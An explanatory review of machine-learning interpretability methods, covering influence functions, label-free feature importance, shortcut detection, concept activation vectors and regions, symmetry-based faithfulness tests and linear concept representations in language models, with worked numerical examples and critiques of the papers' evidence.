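Influence functions, which are gradient-based estimates, assume that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely reach. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested them on small GPT-2-type language models. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported certain facts. They then took test cases that only the first model got right and counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

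The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". It was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where a keyword search found the right sentences every time, and at most 35% for facts. With one method, 66% of the top sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. These sentences may still have helped the model indirectly, so the low shares are not simply error rates.

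*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes retrieval tests, which check whether a method ranks known supporting examples first, from tests that retrain models on random subsets of the data and compare the outputs with the method's predictions. Only the retraining tests check the causal claim directly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. Influence functions target the right quantity, the causal effect of training data, but their estimates are still rough for large networks.

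### Importance without labels

Feature importance methods explain a single number, such as Bob's risk, but many models don't produce one. An autoencoder, for example, learns to compress an input into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the input from that list. Developers often keep only the compressing half, the encoder, and build other models on its output. No number in that output has a predefined meaning, so it isn't obvious which one to explain.

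Crabbé and van der Schaar construct a single number from the whole list. Let $f$ now be the encoder, $x$ the input to explain and $\tilde{x}$ any altered version of it. They define

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle,$$

the inner product of the two representations, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. They then feed $g_x$ to an ordinary importance method such as Integrated Gradients.

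For $f(x) = (x_1, 2x_2)$ at the input (3,1), the representation is (3,2), so $g_x(\tilde{x}) = 3\tilde{x}_1 + 4\tilde{x}_2$. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the features scores of 9 and 4. These sum to 13, the squared length of the representation, as the label-free form of completeness requires.

Rotating the latent space or swapping its axes leaves the scores unchanged, which is desirable because the axes are arbitrary. But shifting the space changes the scores. If the encoder adds 10 to the first entry of every representation, the distances between representations stay the same, and a later layer could cancel the shift by subtracting a constant. Yet the scores become 39 and 4, so the first feature looks almost ten times as important as the second.

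Crabbé and van der Schaar also extend example importance. SimplEx and nearest-neighbour methods need no change, because they use only representations. For influence functions, they differentiate the autoencoder's training loss with respect to the encoder's parameters alone. This does not cover contrastive losses, which train a model to give two altered copies of an image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. Such a loss depends on pairs of inputs, so a single input has no loss to differentiate. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) instead uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, to approximate a network trained without labels. It then uses the kernel to trace a representation back to influential training examples.

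Crabbé and van der Schaar checked the example scores by counting how often the top-scoring examples belonged to the same class as the test input. Methods based on representations usually did better than those based on a loss. But this check favors methods that pick examples resembling the test input, so it can't show which methods better identify the examples that shaped the model.

They also used the scores to compare four MNIST encoders. Three came from autoencoders trained to reproduce images, remove noise or fill in missing parts, and the fourth came from a digit classifier. Correlations between pairs of encoders ranged from 0.31 to 0.44 for the feature scores and from 0.06 to 0.12 for the example scores. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that different training tasks do not yield interchangeable representations. However, their tables compare only encoders trained on different tasks,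 so some of the disagreement could come from the randomness of training.

Their most surprising result is that training a disentangled variational autoencoder (VAE) to separate properties more strongly does not reliably make the entries of its representation depend on different pixels. Designers of these models want each entry to track one property of the image, such as a shape's position or size, and a training setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly this separation is enforced. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 of these models on each of two data sets and computed a separate saliency map for every entry. As $\beta$ rose, the maps became only slightly less alike on MNIST (a Spearman rank correlation of −0.15) and more alike on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes (+0.43). The explanation is that a network can compute both position and size from the edges of a shape, so entries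 that track different properties can depend on the same pixels.

### Choosing the comparison, and finding shortcuts

Label-free importance explains why an input has the representation it has, which is rarely what a user wants to know. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user choose a comparison. Their method, COCOA, uses a corpus, such as X-rays with abnormalities, and a contrasting set called the foil, such as normal X-rays. It explains the input's average similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil. COCOA measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between representations. If it used plain inner products instead, the subtraction would also fix the problem with shifts, because adding a constant vector to every representation would change the result by the same amount for every input.

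Lin and colleagues tested the scores by adding an image's pixels to a blurred copy, most important first, and tracking a classifier's probability for the corpus class. On bone X-rays, with Integrated Gradients, COCOA scored 0.807 and label-free importance 0.631. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, label-free importance scored slightly higher, 0.403 to 0.386. The test favours COCOA because the corpus identifies the class to look for, though a radiologist would usually have that class in mind.

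In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used explanations to look for shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' reactions. The researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on the representations of PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every X-ray from one source correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19 from the other source.

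To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP, a method that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of their features. The model represented two COVID-19 X-rays similarly largely because both carried text annotations. An explanation that only listed similar patients would have reassured a doctor, since the patients did share a diagnosis. Detecting a correct match made for a bad reason requires feature scores, like those from BiLRP or SimplEx's Jacobians.

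The problem also occurred outside medicine. CLIP, a general model of images and text, matched garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photographs. When the researchers put the logo on every truck image, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Such a flaw can pass to every model built on the same representation. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

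Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, rebuild the input itself, whereas SimplEx rebuilds the model's internal representation of it. Their method, DictXAI, writes an image or signal as a weighted sum of a few dictionary elements, such as pen strokes or standard waveforms, and then divides the prediction among them. SimplEx leaves its residual out of the explanation, which is why the mixture for the patient at (3,3) accounted for an output of 4 when the model gave 6. DictXAI keeps the residual as an extra element, so the sum reproduces the input exactly and the prediction doesn't change. The residual has no meaning of its own, but a high score for it would indicate that the dictionary lacks something the model relies on. Schnake and colleagues also corrected a model by removing from its inputs the dictionary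 elements that carried a shortcut.

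## Concept Activation Regions: locating human concepts inside a model

Concept-based methods test whether a model's latent representation captures a human concept, such as a patient's frailty or a zebra's stripes. Concept Activation Regions (CARs) extend an earlier method that represents each concept as a direction in latent space.

### One direction per concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the earlier method, concept activation vectors (CAVs). To study stripes, for example, the user collects striped pictures and random pictures, runs them through the network, and records their latent representations at one layer. A linear probe, a simple classifier with a flat boundary, learns to separate the two groups. The CAV, $w$, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

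A successful probe shows that stripes can be read from the representation. To find out whether they affect the output for class $k$, Kim and colleagues measure how fast the class's score $l_k$ changes as the representation moves along $w$:

$$S_k(x) = w \cdot \nabla l_k(g(x)).$$

The TCAV (Testing with CAVs) score is the share of the class's examples for which $S_k$ is positive. If moving along the stripes direction raises the model's zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score uses only the sign of $S_k$, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

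Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the probe, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

### From a direction to a region

The quality of a CAV depends on its probe, and Crabbé and van der Schaar see no reason to expect a flat boundary to work, because training doesn't include labels for which pictures have stripes. Suppose a network represents each picture by two numbers and puts tigers at (1,1), zebras at (−1,−1), lions at (1,−1) and cows at (−1,1). A linear last step can tell all four apart, for instance by scoring tigers with $x + y$ and lions with $x - y$. But no line separates the striped animals from the others. If one did, the point (0,0)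 would have to be on the striped side, because it is halfway between tigers and zebras, and also on the other side, because it is halfway between lions and cows.

CAR only requires that examples with the concept form clusters apart from those without it. It measures closeness with a kernel $\kappa$, a function that grows as two points get closer. The concept density at a point $h$ is its average closeness to the $N$ positive examples $h^{+}_n$ minus its average closeness to the $N$ negative ones $h^{-}_n$:

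$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h^{+}_n) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h^{-}_n).$$

Suppose closeness is $\kappa = \exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d is the distance, and there is one example of each animal. The tiger has closeness 1 to itself and 0.02 to the zebra, an average of 0.51. Its closeness to both the lion and the cow is 0.14, so the density at the tiger is about $0.51 - 0.14 = +0.37$. The density at the lion is about −0.37.

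Computing the density requires comparing each new input with every example, so CAR instead draws the region with a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples and can produce a curved boundary. The region may have several pieces, in this case one around the tigers and one around the zebras. The TCAR score is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. For stripes, the score is 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows.

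If the kernel depends only on distance, rotating or shifting the latent space changes none of these results. (A shift does change label-free importance.) Stretching the space does change the results. If one layer tripled the first coordinate and the next divided it by three, the model's outputs would stay the same, but the density at the tiger would rise to 0.43. A linear probe could still separate the groups after the stretch. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this kind of difference explicit. It distinguishes versions of the claim that concepts are directions according to which representations each version treats as the same.

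CAR can also score how much each pixel contributes to placing a picture in the striped region. It does this by applying Integrated Gradients, or another feature importance method, to the density instead of the class score. It can't use the support vector classifier's output for this, because that output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient.

### The experiments

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested CAR on three classifiers. One recognised MNIST digits, with concepts such as loops and curvature. Another sorted heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs) into normal and abnormal, with four types of abnormal beat as concepts. The third identified 200 bird species in the CUB data set, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. Each concept had 200 positive and 200 negative examples.

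On held-out examples, the CAR classifiers were more accurate than linear probes, especially in the deeper layers. The advantage depends on the network. With a ResNet-50 trained on the birds, the CAR classifiers averaged 89% accuracy and the linear probes 87%. The linear probes also used a different training algorithm, which may explain part of the gap.

The next test compared each score with the share of examples in the class that show the concept, according to human labels. The table gives the correlations across all class-concept pairs.

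| Data | Pairs | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECG | 8 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB birds | 22,400 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. But TCAR directly estimates the true share of a class's examples that contain the concept, and TCAV was never meant to. Any accurate concept classifier will therefore do well on this comparison. In a two-class model with a linear last step, moving along a CAV in the last hidden layer changes the probability in the same direction for every input, so the TCAV score there can only be 0 or 1 and cannot show that a type of heartbeat is rare.

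The feature scores for most pairs of concepts had little correlation with each other or with ordinary Integrated Gradients, but the same would be true of random scores. The scores for loops and curvature did correlate, at 0.71, which is sensible, but the paper counts every digit with a loop as curved, so the two concepts share many positive examples.

### Present in the model, or used by it?

Unlike TCAV, which measures how outputs respond to a concept, TCAR measures where examples lie in the model's representation space. It is computed from the data set's class labels and the representations produced by $g$, but not from $l$, which turns a representation into an output. Replacing $l$ with a function that always outputs the same class would leave every TCAR score unchanged. A high TCAR score therefore does not show that the model uses the concept.

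One of the paper's robustness tests illustrates the problem. Crabbé and van der Schaar altered MNIST images slightly, choosing the changes that moved the model's predictions most. Even when they altered every test image, TCAR's correlation with the true shares fell only from 0.99 to 0.90. They count this as robustness, but to the extent that the predictions changed and the explanation didn't, it failed to explain those predictions.

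The choice of concepts raises another doubt. Crabbé and van der Schaar picked concepts that they could tie unambiguously to the classes. On MNIST, "loop" means the digits 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9. A good digit classifier already puts each digit in its own cluster, so a flexible boundary might enclose any five digits just as well, even five with nothing in common. The paper doesn't test this by comparing real concepts with arbitrary groups of classes.

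The paper does include permutation tests, which shuffle the concept labels among the examples and refit the classifier. Nearly all the real concepts beat the shuffled ones, apart from some bird concepts in the earlier layers, which rules out chance as the reason the classifiers succeed. The classifiers could still be regrouping classes the network already separates, because shuffling individual examples breaks up those classes, whereas an arbitrary group of classes would keep them whole. The ECG results are better evidence against regrouping. That network learned only to separate normal from abnormal beats, so its classes don't define the four types of abnormal beat used as concepts, although knowing which beats are abnormal would already help a concept classifier.

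Crabbé and van der Schaar's more basic claim, that a network can encode a concept without making it linearly separable, still holds despite these objections. The tiger example shows that this is possible, and accuracy on held-out examples shows that a flexible classifier can extract the information. A later nonlinear layer in the network could also use it. But after the last hidden layer, where CAR's advantage over linear probes is large, usually only a linear step remains, and in the tiger example no linear score can be positive for both striped animals and negative for the other two.

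An appendix to the paper shows how the gradient of the density can replace $w$ in the formula for $S_k$ to examine whether the model uses a concept. This gradient is a local CAV, which can point in different directions for different examples. The main experiments don't use local CAVs.

TCAV is also an unreliable measure of whether a model uses a concept. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) found that CAVs for different concepts can become entangled. When red and triangles appeared together more often in an artificial data set, their CAVs became more alike, so a score for one may partly reflect the other. CAVs can also depend on where the concept appears in the image, and their effect can differ between layers.

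### The prostate-grade case

Crabbé and van der Schaar then asked whether a network had rediscovered a medical concept. They trained the network to predict death from prostate cancer, using American records of 171,942 men. Its inputs included two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tumour tissue looks, but not the grade from 1 to 5 that doctors derive from them. Classifiers on the last hidden layer identified each grade with 90% to 100% accuracy. Higher grades were associated with higher mortality, and the Gleason scores were the most important features for recognising the grades.

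The grade follows from the Gleason scores by a short rule. If they add up to 6 or less, the grade is 1; a 3 followed by a 4 gives grade 2, and a 4 followed by a 3 gives grade 3. A network that only passed the Gleason scores on to its last hidden layer might therefore do well on this test. Crabbé and van der Schaar did not compare the result with a classifier trained directly on the inputs. They also used a linear kernel here, so each region has a flat boundary and the case shows no advantage over CAVs. "Rediscovered" is too strong a word for this result, but it is a useful check that the network kept information doctors consider important.

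### Testing explanations against a model's symmetries

A year later, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) proposed a test of faithfulness that needs no concept labels. They argue that explanations should respect a model's symmetries. For example, if an ECG model gives the same prediction when the recording shifts in time, its saliency map should shift with the recording, while the most relevant examples and the concepts present should stay the same. They scored each method by how closely its explanations met this requirement, averaged over many transformations. They tested models for time series, images, text, graphs and 3D point clouds.

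Feature methods with a random baseline, such as Gradient SHAP, often failed. A baseline of zeros is safer because shifting it leaves it unchanged. Example-based methods that use the model's loss, such as influence functions, always passed because the loss depends on the input only through the prediction, which the transformation doesn't change. Example-based methods that use representations, along with CAV and CAR, passed reliably only at layers whose output the transformation didn't change.

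Averaging an explanation over transformed copies of the input can fix its failure to respect the model's symmetry, and CAR needed fewer copies than CAV. Feature methods often did much worse with models that were only approximately symmetric. In one case, as the model trained, its predictions stayed almost unchanged under the transformations but its gradients lost the symmetry.

Failing this test is good evidence against an explanation of a perfectly symmetric model, but passing it is only weak evidence in favour, because uninformative explanations can also pass. A saliency map that copied the ECG would shift exactly as the ECG did, and a method that reported the same concepts for every input would be perfectly invariant.

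### Linear concepts in language models

Whether concepts are directions has become a major question about language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using that term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature a network uses is a direction, and in the weak version, some are.

The strong version has good counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe could still separate one day from the other six, but no single direction can represent the whole cycle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false", but accepts that directions approximate many features well, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. The weak version is hard to refute, and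 Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, layer, feature definition and data.

Their best illustration is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. As in the tiger example, colour combines two simpler facts, because a stone is black if it is mine and I play black, or if it is yours and you play black. A real drawback of CAR's flexibility is that its curved boundary might have separated black from white anyway, which would have given the researchers less reason to look for the simpler description.

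*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes whether a model stores features linearly from whether a linear reader can recover them, two questions that a probe tests together. It proves a gap between linear and nonlinear readers even when the storage is linear, so a failed linear probe does not prove that the storage is nonlinear.

Safety researchers want to find concepts such as deception inside language models, and their main tools still assume linearity. Lee and colleagues list 2025 work that found directions for truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. Sparse autoencoders also find directions, but without labelled examples, so the user doesn't have to think of the concept first. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used one to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, security vulnerabilities and the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening the bridge feature made the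 model write about the bridge. An intervention like this tests whether a concept affects the output, which neither a probe's accuracy nor a TCAR score can do.

### Can a concept explanation reproduce the output?

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) tests whether a whole list of concepts accounts for a prediction, which intervening on one concept doesn't show. It studies methods that discover concepts automatically and give each one an importance. Its measure computes the model's outputs from the explanation alone, by multiplying each concept's strength by its importance and adding up the results. It then compares these totals with the model's actual outputs for all classes.

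They first tested the measure itself, using the network's own final weights as a perfect explanation and then replacing parts of it with random numbers. An older measure gave random importances the same perfect score as the true ones. Another measure, which trains an extra network to do the reconstruction, matched the model's top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with a fully random one, because the extra network produced the matches, not the explanation. Only Kumar and Ahuja's measure ranked the explanations correctly.

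They then tested seven methods on an object classifier, with five concepts per class. The error, from 0 to 1, is the share of probability that the explanation puts on the wrong classes. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, 0.195. ICE had an error of 0.628 even though it picked the model's top class for 98.9% of images, so matching the top class is a poor sign of faithfulness.

The measure works only at the final layer, and Kumar and Ahuja did not test CAR. The comparison could not include TCAR scores as they stand, because they provide no rule for computing an output.

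### Choosing the concepts

Concept bottleneck models have such a rule built in. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the network first predicts human concepts, such as bone spurs in an X-ray, then computes its answer, such as arthritis severity, from those predictions alone. The original models were about as accurate as standard networks. Their weakness is leakage, where the number meant for one concept also carries other information that helps the final prediction. The developer also has to choose the concepts before training.

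In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (NeurIPS 2024), Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar ask what makes a good set of concepts. They analyse how a linear predictor that uses only the concepts compares with one that uses the full representation. Having fewer concepts helps the predictor learn from little data, but leaving out something relevant hurts its performance, especially as the data grow. Concepts also help when the training data contain a misleading pattern, such as dogs photographed outdoors and cats indoors, provided the chosen concepts are unrelated to the setting. In experiments on two image collections, their bottleneck models beat predictors that used the full representation, particularly with few examples or when the test images differed from the training images. CAR has no equivalent analysis. It tests each concept separately, so every concept on a user's list can score highly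 even if the list omits the one that matters.

Work on both problems has continued in 2026. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, also from CVPR, proposes a measure of how well a set of concepts suits a data set. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) reduce the labelling needed by training a model on a broad concept such as "contains vegetables", then using sparse autoencoders to find narrower ones inside it, such as onions and carrots. An expert names each new concept by looking at the training examples that activate it most strongly.
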